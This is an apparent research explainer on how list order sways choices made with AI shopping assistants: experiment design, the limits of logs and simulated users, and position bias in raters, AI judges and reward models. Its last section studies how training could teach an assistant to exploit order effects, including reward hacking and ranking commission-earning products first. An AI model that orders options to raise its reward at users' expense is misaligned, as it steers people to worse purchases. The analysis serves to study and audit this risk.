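The model can also be too simple, because it multiplies any product's appeal by the same amount when that product comes first. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) argues that the effect of a position often depends on features such as brand recognition or how good the product looks, so it gives every combination of product and position its own score. For the headphones, this means estimating 15 numbers instead of six. Researchers can fit both versions and check whether the extra nine numbers improve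 the fit by more than chance would explain. If all 24 orders appear equally often, they can also test for contrast between neighbours by adding terms for which product came just before.

Position scores describe an order effect but don't explain it. In *A simple satisficing model*, people chose between bottles arranged from left to right, or chose none. Bottles further to the right had lower scores, as we would expect if people were satisficing and read from left to right. But once the model included a score for each position, there was little evidence that people were satisficing.

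### How many people?

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. To compare two groups, the usual formula is:

*people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

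For a rise from 20% to 25%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group. Smaller effects need far more people:

| Share when last | Share when first | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,510 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 27% | 570 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |

A researcher who cared only about headphones A could put them first for 1,090 people and last for another 1,090. In the full design, A is first for a quarter of participants and last for another quarter, so the same comparison needs about 4,360 people. Rounding up to 4,368 gives 182 people for each of the 24 orders.

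Measuring the average order effect over all four products takes fewer people because it uses everyone's choice, whereas the comparison for A uses only the people who saw A first or last. If 27.5% of participants choose whichever product is first and 22.5% choose whichever is last, about 1,560 people in total are enough to detect the 5-point difference. With all 4,368 participants, the experiment could detect an average difference of about 3 points.

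For less standard designs, researchers can simulate the experiment many times and count how often the analysis finds the effect. Baig and colleagues did this before testing their models and calculated that 3,024 lists of five hotels would be enough to detect a 2.9-point advantage for first place.

With 1,560 people, the margin of error on the average difference is about 3.5 points, which is too wide to rule out a small effect. To claim that position makes practically no difference, researchers have to name the largest effect they would consider negligible and then show that the real effect is smaller. Baig and colleagues set this limit at 1.5 points for hotel features. If the headphone effect is really zero, showing that it is below 2 points would take about 10,700 people.

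### Inattention or trust?

An experiment can separate inattention from trust in the ranking by telling some participants that the order is random, as Fong and colleagues did in a shopping experiment.

In the headphone experiment, half of the participants would read "We shuffled these four products, so their order tells you nothing about them." The other half would read a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant, such as when the researchers last checked the prices. Both groups would get a message because any extra message might make people read more carefully. If only one group got a message, its effect on attention would look like an effect on trust.

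Suppose the first product leads the last by 5 points among people who got the irrelevant message and by 2 points among those who knew the order was shuffled. Trust in the assistant's ranking would then account for about 3 points, and inattention or effort for the other 2.

This works only if people read the message and believe it. A short question before the choice can check whether they understood it. Fong and colleagues tested whether participants understood how their payment worked, repeated the instructions for those who answered incorrectly, and disqualified those who failed both questions twice. They also paid participants a small bonus for accurately estimating the probability that the product in first place had a higher hidden value than the one in third.

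A similar question about the headphones would measure trust directly. Without one, researchers have to make assumptions about what people believe. For example, *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022), a study of consumers searching ranked lists, has no separate data on consumers' beliefs, so it assumes they know how product features are distributed. Fong and colleagues found that if people are slow to learn how a list works, assuming their beliefs are correct can even make products near the top appear to take *more* effort to examine.

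Separating the explanations requires a large sample. If half of a 5-point effect comes from trust, the two groups' effects will differ by only 2.5 points, and each group's effect has its own margin of error. Detecting that difference takes about 25,000 people, 16 times as many as detecting the effect itself. A smaller study could be worthwhile if trust accounts for most of the effect, or if each person makes several choices.

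The experiment could also underestimate how much people trust the order of recommendations from their usual assistant, because the chat page is new to them. In the experiment by Fong and colleagues, frequent online shoppers showed no more sign of trusting the unfamiliar list than people who rarely shopped online.

### Adding a voice assistant

To test whether listeners favour the last product, researchers can have a computer voice read the same saved descriptions aloud in the same 24 orders. It should read them all at the same speed, with equal pauses between them. Participants would see no product names on the screen and would answer by saying the name of the headphones they want, because an answer like "the first one" would reintroduce the numbering.

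All participants should pass a sound test before the researchers assign them to reading or listening. If only the listeners took the test, people with poor speakers or noisy homes would drop out of one group but not the other, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

To separate the effect of sound from the effect of being unable to look back, a third group could read the descriptions one at a time on the screen, for as long as the voice takes to read each one. Here is an invented set of results:

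| How people receive the list | Share choosing the first product | Share choosing the last product |
|---|---|---|
| Written, all at once | 29% | 25% |
| Written, one at a time | 24% | 28% |
| Spoken | 24% | 29% |

In this example, most of the shift from primacy to recency comes from seeing the products one at a time, and hearing them adds little. If the second row looked like the first, the shift would come from hearing them.

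Participants could list the headphones they remember, but only after choosing, since trying to recall the list first could change their choice. If they forget the middle products but choose the last one no more often than the first, memory alone is unlikely to produce recency.

### Testing the order of questions

Researchers can test question order with a split ballot, as in the polls. Before recommending headphones, the assistant might ask "How much would you like to spend?" and "How important is sound quality to you?" A random half of the participants gets the price question first, and the other half gets the sound question first. The researchers then compare how many people in each half choose the most expensive pair.

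A bare swap like this can show that the two orders lead to different choices, but not which order changed them. A control group that sees the list without answering any questions makes that possible. In the table, the two question orders always give 30% and 36%, and only the control group differs:

| Share choosing the most expensive pair | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price question first | 30% | 30% | 30% |
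| Sound question first | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| No questions | 36% | 30% | 25% |

In case 1, asking about price first makes people spend less, and asking about sound first doesn't change their choices. In case 2, asking about sound first makes them spend more. In case 3, both orders increase spending, but asking about sound first increases it more. A company that didn't want its questions to affect people's choices would ask about sound first in case 1 and price first in case 2, but neither order would work in case 3. Each group would need about 960 people to detect a difference between 30% and 36%.

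Question order can also change participants' answers. Half of the participants in the split ballot answer the price question first, so their budgets provide a baseline. If people name a higher budget after the sound question, the cause could be thinking about sound or simply having already answered a question. To distinguish these causes, another group could answer an unrelated question, such as what kind of phone they own, before the price question. If their budgets match the baseline, the subject of the sound question is responsible for the increase.

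All groups should see the same four headphones, so that the products don't differ between groups along with the questions. The researchers should balance the order of the headphones within each group. The headphones should suit almost any answer, so that the fixed list doesn't seem odd. A second version of the experiment could let the assistant choose products as it usually does, which would measure the total effect of question order, including its effect on the list.

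### Stakes, repeated choices and follow-up questions

**Real stakes** give people a reason to read the list. A lottery creates them at a modest cost, because any choice might count but only one participant in 50 wins. With 4,368 participants, the prizes would cost about $5,200. Winners keep the rest of the $60 so that price matters to them; otherwise, many people would pick the most expensive pair. But a one in 50 chance is a weaker incentive than spending one's own money, so the experiment may still overstate how much position affects real purchases.

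An experiment can recruit fewer people if each participant makes several choices, such as choosing headphones, a backpack, a desk lamp and a kettle. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so four choices from one person provide less information than four from different people. If the correlation between choosing the first product in one task and in another is 0.1, four choices from one person provide about as much information as 3.1 independent choices, and about 1,420 people could replace the 4,368 who would each make one choice.

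The risk is *carryover*, in which one task affects the next. Someone who regrets choosing the first headphones listed may read the list of backpacks more carefully. After several lists, participants may also work out that the order is random. According to Penn State's guide, researchers usually consider only the effect of one treatment on the next, because if that effect is negligible, longer-lasting ones tend to be too.

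In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing questions about hospital policies. To deal with carryover, they had half of the participants answer one set of questions first and half answer the other set first, with unrelated "memory-cleansing" questions in between.

The headphone researchers could do the same, using a Williams design to order the four tasks. They should also analyse each person's first task separately, because no earlier task could have affected it. If first place adds 5 points in the first task and 1 point in the fourth, the average across all four would understate the effect on someone who asks for a single recommendation.

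Follow-up questions are a normal part of a chat, but they can confound the experiment. If a participant asks "Which has the best battery?", the assistant has to write a new answer, which may favour the product it read about first. The model's position bias would then be mixed up with the effect of the order the participant saw. To prevent this, researchers can give the assistant its own copy of the four descriptions in a separately randomised order. They can also instruct it to answer only from the specifications.

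The analysis must count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they asked a follow-up question. Suppose 1,000 people see A first and 1,000 see it last, and 200 in each group choose it, so position has no effect on how many people choose A. When A is first, 300 people who don't want it ask what else there is and then choose something else, while nobody asks when A is last. If a researcher dropped everyone who asked a question, A's share would be 29% (200 of 700) when it was first and 20% (200 of 1,000) when it was last, a 9-point difference caused entirely by dropping those people.

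A simple version of the experiment could ban follow-up questions, and another could allow them. Comparing the two would show whether allowing questions reduces the order effect, as it might if people use their questions to examine the later products.

### Planning the analysis and debriefing participants

Researchers could analyse an experiment like this by reporting the first-versus-last difference, the result for any one of the four positions or products, or results from only the people who passed an attention check. If they choose after seeing the results, they may pick whichever comparison looks largest. Preregistering the analysis prevents this. For the headphones, researchers would preregister the average first-versus-last difference as the main result, along with the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone, and how they will treat people who leave early.

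Researchers can change a plan as long as they disclose the change. Fong and colleagues found a coding error in a fourth condition of their first study, so they dropped it from the analysis and ran that condition again in the second study. Salvi and colleagues had planned a logistic model but reported a linear one because it gives results directly in percentage points, and they noted that both models gave nearly identical results. Baig and colleagues created a cryptographic hash of their design files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, so they could prove the design came before the data.

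The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the risk is about 19%. The *Holm procedure*, which Baig and colleagues used for their 12 main hypotheses, keeps it at 5% or below. It starts with the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) and applies a strict threshold, which it relaxes at each step until a test fails. Here is an invented example with four tests from the headphone study:

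| Test | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First versus last place | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Spoken versus written | 0.015 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Question order | 0.030 | 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 | No |
| Knowing that the order is random | 0.040 | 0.05 | No, because an earlier test failed |

Stricter thresholds also reduce power, so it helps to have few main tests. At a threshold of 0.0125, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,550 people per group instead of 1,090. For exploratory questions, such as whether the effect differs between products, researchers can use a more lenient method. Salvi and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

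Most participants can't be told the purpose of the study in advance, since people who expect a test of position might deliberately avoid the first product. The researchers should therefore explain the purpose at the end and let everyone choose again before the lottery. The second choice protects people who feel that the order misled them, but the number who switch isn't a reliable measure of how many were misled. The explanation itself may put some people off their original choice, as it may have in the e-book experiment.

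## Can usage logs or simulated users replace an experiment with people?

Measuring a 5-point order effect takes more than a thousand people. Companies that run assistants already have records of a huge number of conversations, and a language model can simulate a shopper very cheaply. Either would be a far cheaper way to measure the effect, if the results were accurate.

### What a falling click rate means

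The simplest way to look for an order effect in a log is to compare people's responses to items at different positions in a list. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues made this comparison for Timee, a Japanese app for one-off work shifts, in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026). Its recommendation page lists 16 jobs, and users can save a job to hear about new shifts. Users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the job in 16th place than the one in first.

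Timee's usual software picks the 16 jobs that each user seems most likely to save, and nobody shuffled them. The jobs near the top may simply have been better. With invented rates, three quite different situations produce the same 10-point fall:

| What matters | First place | 16th place |
|---|---|---|
| Only position | 100% look × 15% like it = 15% | 33% look × 15% like it = 5% |
| Only quality | 100% look × 15% like it = 15% | 100% look × 5% like it = 5% |
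| Both | 100% look × 15% like it = 15% | 50% look × 10% like it = 5% |

The log contains only the 15% and the 5%. Sekiya and colleagues therefore call their result descriptive, not causal. More data would not help, since they already had 814,432 showings of a job. They also ran a field experiment, but it changed which jobs people saw, not their order in the list.

### Repairing the log

Randomizing the order for a few visitors solves this problem. Suppose a shop swaps the first and third laptops for a random 1% of its visitors, and 18% of visitors click one of these laptops when it is in first place and 9% when it is in third. The laptop and the mix of visitors are the same, so the difference must come from position. Under the position-based model, people are half as likely to look at third place as at first (9 ÷ 18 = 0.5). Researchers call this ratio the *propensity* of third place.

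Companies don't always want to run live experiments. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), of the travel site Viator, write in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* that firms plan these experiments months ahead, and that managers can resist giving them traffic when there is little to spare.

Sometimes an item changes position without an experiment, for a reason unrelated to its quality or the person viewing it. Ursu used one such case, in which advertisements pushed Expedia's fifth hotel down to sixth place on the screen. A software update that reorders a shop's laptops overnight might be another. But a laptop that drops to third place because of bad reviews would have lost clicks anyway.

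Petrov and colleagues tried to hold quality constant instead. For 8,439 searches on Viator, they had GPT-4o mini score how well each trip suited the search, from 0 to 100, one trip at a time. They then compared click rates across positions for trips with the same score. Viator shows its results in a grid, and the estimated chance that people looked at a trip did not fall steadily from one position to the next. In the second row, people were about 10% more likely to look at the fourth trip than at the third.

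This works only if the score captures all the relevant information that Viator's ranking software uses. To check this, Petrov and colleagues compared trips with excellent, good and fair scores, and got almost the same propensities from each group. That is encouraging but not decisive, because all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. If Viator's software also uses sales data, for example, the trips near the top will be better than their scores suggest in all three groups.

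Once researchers have the propensities, they can correct click counts for position with *inverse-propensity weighting*, which counts each click as 1 ÷ propensity. Suppose 1,000 people see laptop A in first place and 180 click on it, while another 1,000 see laptop B in third place and 120 click. Third place has a propensity of 0.5, so each click on B counts as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, for a total of 240. B is the more appealing laptop, although A got more clicks.

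The weight removes the effect of position from an estimate of quality. Researchers can't use it to measure that effect, because they have to know how position affects clicks before they can calculate the weight.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for the method to work. Every item must have some chance of being seen, people who see an item must click according to how well it suits them, and no unrecorded factor may influence both what people see and what suits them. A wrong propensity can reverse the conclusion. If the true figure for third place were 0.8, B's clicks would count as only 150, fewer than A's 180, and clicks alone generally don't reveal the mistake. When people click an item partly because they trust the ranking, the second condition fails, and correcting for where people look does not remove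 the effect of that trust.

### Why chat logs are harder to use

These methods all assume that an item's description stays the same when its position changes, but in a chat the description usually changes too. Suppose an assistant lists a laptop first and praises it at length, and every reader looks at it and 30% click. When the assistant lists it third, with one flat line, 80% of readers look at it and 15% of those click. The overall click rate falls from 30% to 12%, so an analyst would conclude that only 40% of readers look at third place. The true figure is 80%, and the rest of the drop comes from the wording. This error could be large in practice, since arguments mattered far more than placement in the e-book experiment.

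Chat logs contain some useful randomness, because two people who send the same request can get the same laptops in different orders. But few people send exactly the same request after the same conversation. The laptops' descriptions also vary between replies, so comparing those replies would measure the effect of the whole reply rather than of order alone.

Users can also choose without clicking. Someone may read three recommendations, close the chat and buy one in a shop the next day. Suppose 100 users buy the first laptop listed and 100 buy the third. Of those who buy the first, 60 trust the assistant's top choice enough to go straight to a shop. Only 20 of those who buy the third do the same, and the others click to check the details. The log then shows 40 clicks on the first laptop and 80 on the third, which looks like a strong recency effect even though both sold equally well. With a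 voice assistant, there may be nothing to click.

Purchase records could fill in some of the missing choices. A company could also control the wording by showing saved descriptions, in random order, in a small share of live conversations. It would then be running an experiment and recording the results in its log.

### Simulated users and question order

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person, such as a nurse with $1,000 to spend on a laptop. Researchers can show it a list with laptop A first, then show it the same list with A last in a new session, where it has no memory of its first choice. But simulated choices are evidence about people only if the model responds to order as people do.

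Researchers have long doubted that simulated users can replace people. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test that used survey design as a case study, found that models responded to changes of wording differently from people, though the models of that period are now long out of date.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models, including on question order. In a survey experiment, 843 Americans rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. A random half answered about the closer project first. Eight small open-weight models answered the same questions in the role of Democrats, Republicans or independents who rented or owned their homes.

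Among people, moving the project closer reduced support by 0.285 points more for owners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this result, with a gap of 0.242, but its gap changed by 0.367 points when the question order changed. That implies a gap of about 0.06 points when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when it came second. A researcher who used only one order would therefore have found either almost no difference between owners and renters or a large one.

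Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also shifted significantly, by 0.10 to 0.37 points. The human shift was 0.036 points and not significant. Its margin of error is about 0.2 points either way, so people might have an order effect as large as Gemma's or Mistral's, though probably not as large as Qwen's. Cai and colleagues did not directly test the difference between models and people.

The simulated respondents were also much too alike. Within a typical group, such as Republican renters, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance of people's. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3, at least half the comparisons showed no variation. If every simulated Republican renter gives the same answer, changing the order will change all of their answers or none, as with the near-certain answers in Kang's audit.

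Question-order effects also depend on how the answers to different questions are related. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), small models answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey as members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Training a model on text written by members of a group brought its answers to single questions closer to that group's. But neither this training nor telling a model which group to represent reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions. The models answered each question separately, so this is indirect evidence about order effects.

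### A synthetic Korean panel

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested the order of a whole questionnaire. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 36 questions in the role of 1,141 invented Koreans, each with a written life story. It did so three times in a fixed order and once with the questions shuffled separately for each persona. Five of the eight services they measured had significant changes in reported use:

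| Service | Fixed order | Random order | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | 22.9% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 13.8% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Metaverse | 1.6% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

The three fixed-order runs never differed by more than 2.8 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of these changes. For short-form video, 32% of personas gave a different answer when the order was random, compared with 14% between two runs in the same order. Shuffling moved three of the five results closer to the real survey and the other two further away. The real survey did not shuffle its questions, so nobody knows how much its respondents' answers would have changed.

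### Copying people who decide with a chatbot

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, come closer to the situation of an assistant's user. They had 1,100 people answer a chatbot's questions about an everyday subject, such as music, and then make an unrelated decision in the same chat. The study tested *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever one already has. For example, some participants read that they already worked at College A and had an offer from College B, and others read the reverse. After a simple conversation, they chose as follows:

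| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen when the alternative was |
|---|---|---|
| Job at College A | 70% | 53% |
| Budget split 60/40 | 51% | 14% |
| Moderate-risk investment | 74% | 22% |

A more demanding conversation beforehand made no significant difference.

Pilli and Nallur then gave four GPT models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked for that person's decision. They report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the human pattern of bias under two of three prompts, but often not its size. For the college jobs, the effect size was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, on a scale with a maximum of 3.14.

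These effect sizes are hard to interpret. Pilli and Nallur report no significant bias for the investments, although the counts show the largest difference there. They appear to have calculated the human figures by comparing how often people kept one investment (74%) with how often they kept the other (78%), a difference that would be zero even if everybody always kept what they had. If they calculated the models' figures the same way, a model that picked College A whatever its current job could score near the maximum without any status quo bias. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models shared people's bias, even in direction.

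The predictions for individuals are more informative. At best, GPT-4.1 was right about 68% of the time and the newer GPT-5 62%. Replacing what participants had said in the conversation with random text made the predictions only slightly worse, so the models were evidently basing them mostly on the decision rather than the person making it.

The study also doesn't measure an order effect. For the jobs and the budget, keeping the status quo was always listed first. Some of the people who stayed at College A may have chosen that option because it came first. Listing "move" first for half of the participants would have separated this effect from a preference for the status quo.

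### What simulation is good for

Simulated users are useful for piloting an experiment. Before recruiting thousands of people for the headphone experiment, researchers could run a few hundred simulated shoppers through it. The pilot might reveal a program that fails to shuffle the list, a pair of headphones that everyone chooses, or an answer that the software can't record.

They can also help **find faults in questions**. The Korean survey called short-form video an "OTT service", a term that usually means subscription streaming. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, reported use in Gemini's answers rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. This shows which question to test on a few real respondents, though it doesn't show that real respondents misunderstood it.

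Kim and Cho conclude that panels of simulated users have diagnostic value but can't replace a survey. They also tried correcting the panel with real answers, but once they had between 250 and 860 of these, depending on the model, using only the real answers worked better. An experiment to detect a 5-point order effect would need more real people than that, although Kim and Cho's figures concern how many people use a service, not order effects. A correction learned from the 2024 survey also predicted the 2025 results less well than reusing the 2024 results did, so a correction worked out for headphones might fail for laptops.

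A simulated effect size can also reflect the model's own position bias. If simulated shoppers favour the first headphones, the cause may be how the model processes a list rather than how people choose. In the tests by Cherep and colleagues, some models had position biases far larger than people's, and in opposite directions. Small choices in the set-up also affect the results. In the housing study, asking three models for an explanation before the answer changed between 21% and 35% of their answers.

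A researcher could therefore get almost any order effect by changing the model or the prompt, and would need results on order effects in people to know which to believe. Other results from people would not be enough, because Qwen came closest to people on the difference between owners and renters, yet that difference nearly vanished when the questions came in one order.

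## Do assistants learn in training to exploit order effects?

Assistants could learn to exploit order effects if training rewards them for what users choose and those choices depend on order. A limited search found no experiment that trained an assistant and then checked whether it had learned to do this. Researchers have tested several parts of the process using reward models, models trained on simulated customers, and laboratory games with people.

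An assistant *exploits* an order effect when it has learned to arrange options so that its reward goes up but the user is served less well. The reward is the number that training increases, such as a reward model's score or a count of sales. Exploitation doesn't require any intention to mislead, because training makes orders that raise the reward more common whether or not the model could explain why they raise it.

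Good ranking and obedience can produce the same list. Suppose an assistant puts a $1,200 laptop above a $900 one. If the $1,200 laptop suits the user better, listing it first is good ranking, even if she picks it only because it comes first. Or the operator, the company that runs the assistant, may have told it to promote that laptop, as the researchers did with certain titles in the e-book experiment. Two changes to the situation would separate these explanations:

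| Why the $1,200 laptop comes first | With no instruction to promote it | When the $900 laptop suits the user better |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | Stays first | Moves down |
| Operator's instruction | Moves down, unless it suits her better | Stays first |
| Exploitation | Stays first | Stays first |

Sales figures can't show whether an assistant is helping users or exploiting them. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, makes this point about A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of its product to different users and compares the bookings. Such a test can't distinguish a message that steers travellers towards a poor match with a high commission from one that finds them a better trip.

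### A case with two products

A small invented case shows when training would teach an assistant to use order. Two products, A and B, are equally good, and every user buys one of them. The assistant's reward is 1 if the user takes A and 0 if she takes B. Users take A 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If *p* is the chance that the assistant lists A first, then

*average reward = 0.55p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.10p*

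Training doesn't set *p* directly. It adjusts a score, *s*, which a logit turns into a probability: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A small rise in the score increases *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

*gradient = p(1 − p) × 0.10*

The gradient is the rate at which the average reward rises with the score. It is positive for any *p* between 0 and 1, so every step of training pushes A towards the top. If each step adds the gradient to the score, an assistant that starts with no preference changes as follows:

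| Chance of listing A first | Gradient | Steps needed from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.019 | about 50 |
| 90% | 0.009 | about 130 |
| 99% | 0.001 | about 1,080 |

A modest order effect in users can therefore train the assistant to list A first almost every time. Without a counteracting force, a smaller effect would produce the same result more slowly. Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a common form of penalty, the assistant settles where the log-odds of listing A first equal the order effect divided by the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 0.05, a 10-point order effect leads it to list A first 88% of the time, and a 1-point effect only 55%.

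Chance also makes small effects hard to detect, because training uses individual purchases rather than the true purchase rates of 55% and 45%. At the start of training, it takes about 400 conversations for the estimated gradient to be two standard errors above zero with this 10-point order effect, and about 40,000 with a 1-point effect.

The gradient is zero if users ignore order, because the 0.10 becomes 0. It is also zero if every purchase earns the same reward, because the reward is then 1 every time for both orders.

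The users in this example lose nothing, since the products are equally good. Exploitation begins when one product suits them better. Suppose B is worth 9 to the user and A only 4, and she takes A 40% of the time when it is first and 30% when it is second:

| What training rewards | Average reward with A first | Average reward with B first | Order it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of A | 0.40 | 0.30 | A first |
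| Commission ($10 for A, $6 for B) | $7.60 | $7.20 | A first |
| Any purchase | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Value to the user | 7.0 | 7.5 | B first |

Users respond to order in the same way in all four rows, but the assistant uses that response against them under the first two rewards and to help them under the last.

### Human raters and AI judges

Human raters usually compare whole responses, and they may favour one because of where it appears on the screen. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared two responses to each prompt. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and had no overall preference in the rest.

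Recency is one possible reason, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first. Either explanation could account for this difference, because raters saw both responses while scoring them.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report an almost exactly even split in human preferences between first and second responses. But they took the preferences from existing datasets and then assigned the two positions at random, which would produce an even split however strongly the original raters had favoured one side of the screen. The result is therefore not evidence of whether raters favoured either side.

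The results for AI judges are informative because the judges did read the responses in the new order. Across 27,734 pairs, GPT-5.1 preferred the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore get a larger position bias than HelpSteer2 has.

An assistant doesn't learn how to order laptops within a response from either kind of bias alone. A standard reward model scores one response at a time, and the assistant has no control over which response a rater sees first. The bias also cancels out if raters see the responses in random order. Suppose raters would prefer response X to response Y 60% of the time if position had no effect, but coming second raises a response's win rate by 2.5 percentage points and coming first lowers it by the same amount. X then wins 57.5% of comparisons when it comes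 first and 62.5% when it comes second, which averages 60%.

If raters don't see responses in random order, the reward model can learn something false, probably about style. For example, if one model's responses appear second more often and gain from recency, the reward model may overvalue that model's writing style, regardless of how its lists are ordered.

Raters' scores could teach an assistant to exploit the order of items in a response only if the same list scored differently when reordered. This might happen if raters judged a long answer mainly by its first item. An assistant could then earn high scores by listing an impressive-looking laptop first and choosing the rest carelessly. A rater who doesn't have to buy or carry the laptop may not notice that a plainer one lower down suits the request better. This mechanism is plausible, but the preference data from these two studies can't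 test it because they don't compare the same items in different orders.

### Position bias in reward models

Reward models can have order effects too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four close to the best available and one older model based on DeBERTa. In the free-text test, the user's message asked a question and then named four possible answers in a sentence. The researchers put the correct answer first or last in that sentence and measured how often the reward model scored it highest.

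The table shows the difference in accuracy between the two placements, in percentage points, for four sets of questions:

| Reward model | Place it favoured overall | School maths | Academic subjects | Questions with plausible wrong answers | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Last | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
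| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

For the four newer models, 13 of the 16 gaps are below 10 points. But even a strong reward model can have a large bias on one kind of question and none on another. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest accuracy of the five on a general test of reward models, and its gap still ranged from 0 to 24.3 points.

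The options in this experiment were in the user's message, not in the assistant's answer. For a shopping assistant, the closest equivalent is the list of candidate products it is given. If a reward model gives a higher score to a reply that names the first laptop in that list, training will push the assistant to recommend whichever product is listed first, even if order has no effect on users. The formula from the two-product case still applies, with the difference between the reward model's scores in place of the 0.10.

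This would be a form of *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The assistant would exploit an order effect in the reward model rather than one in people. Users could still end up with worse laptops, because the assistant would have a stronger model position bias.

Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, so they haven't shown that an assistant would learn the bias from a reward model. Their questions also had correct answers. A reward model may depend more on position when several laptops are acceptable, as many assistants do when products are hard to tell apart, but that would have to be tested separately.

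Researchers could easily test whether the order inside an answer affects its score. They could write a reply that describes three laptops, rearrange the descriptions into all six possible orders, and have the reward model score each version. Averaging over many sets of laptops would show whether replies score higher when the cheapest, the most expensive or the most suitable laptop comes first. Higher scores for putting the most suitable one first would be reassuring.

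Reward models can be only partly corrected. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal numbers that indicated the position of the chosen answer, and removed it. On school maths, DeBERTa's gap fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell only from 24.3 to 19.1. Average accuracy on the general test fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues found another bias that could strengthen order effects indirectly. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the reward models were about 23 points less accurate, on average, at choosing it over a wrong answer. Training with such a reward model could lead an assistant to name a confident top pick instead of saying "any of these three would do". If users trust that pick, first place would influence their choices more. The researchers did not test recommendations, so this is only a hypothesis.

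### Rewards from clicks and sales

Assistants could learn to exploit order effects most directly from rewards for clicks and sales, because those rewards come from people who have just seen the list. But rewarding clicks doesn't necessarily work against users. Suppose 90% of users look at the first laptop in a list and 45% look at the second. Of the users who look at each laptop, 50% find laptop A appealing enough to click and 20% find laptop B appealing enough to click. Listing A first produces 0.54 clicks per user (0.45 + 0.09), and listing B first produces about 0.41 (0.18 + 0.225). Rewarding clicks therefore teaches the assistant to put the more appealing laptop first, which is good ranking if appeal reflects what suits the user.

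Commissions can reverse this. If a click on B earns four times as much as a click on A, the assistant earns 0.81 per user by listing A first and 0.945 by listing B first, even though fewer people want laptop B.

It is easy to confuse exploitation with an error in reading the clicks. Gupta describes a model in which users sometimes click on an unsuitable item because it is near the top:

*chance of a click in place k = αₖ × chance that the item is relevant + βₖ*

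Here *βₖ* is the share of users who would click an irrelevant item in place *k*. Suppose *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.2 in first place, while *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.05 in third. A laptop relevant to 30% of users would get clicks from 38% of all users in first place, while one relevant to 50% would get clicks from only 25% in third. Software that treats clicks as a direct measure of relevance will rate the first laptop higher and leave it in first place.

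The users suffer because the software has misjudged the laptops, and an accurate correction for position would fix that mistake. The correction would not fix exploitation, because in the commission example an assistant could have a perfectly accurate estimate of which laptop people prefer and still earn more by listing the other one first.

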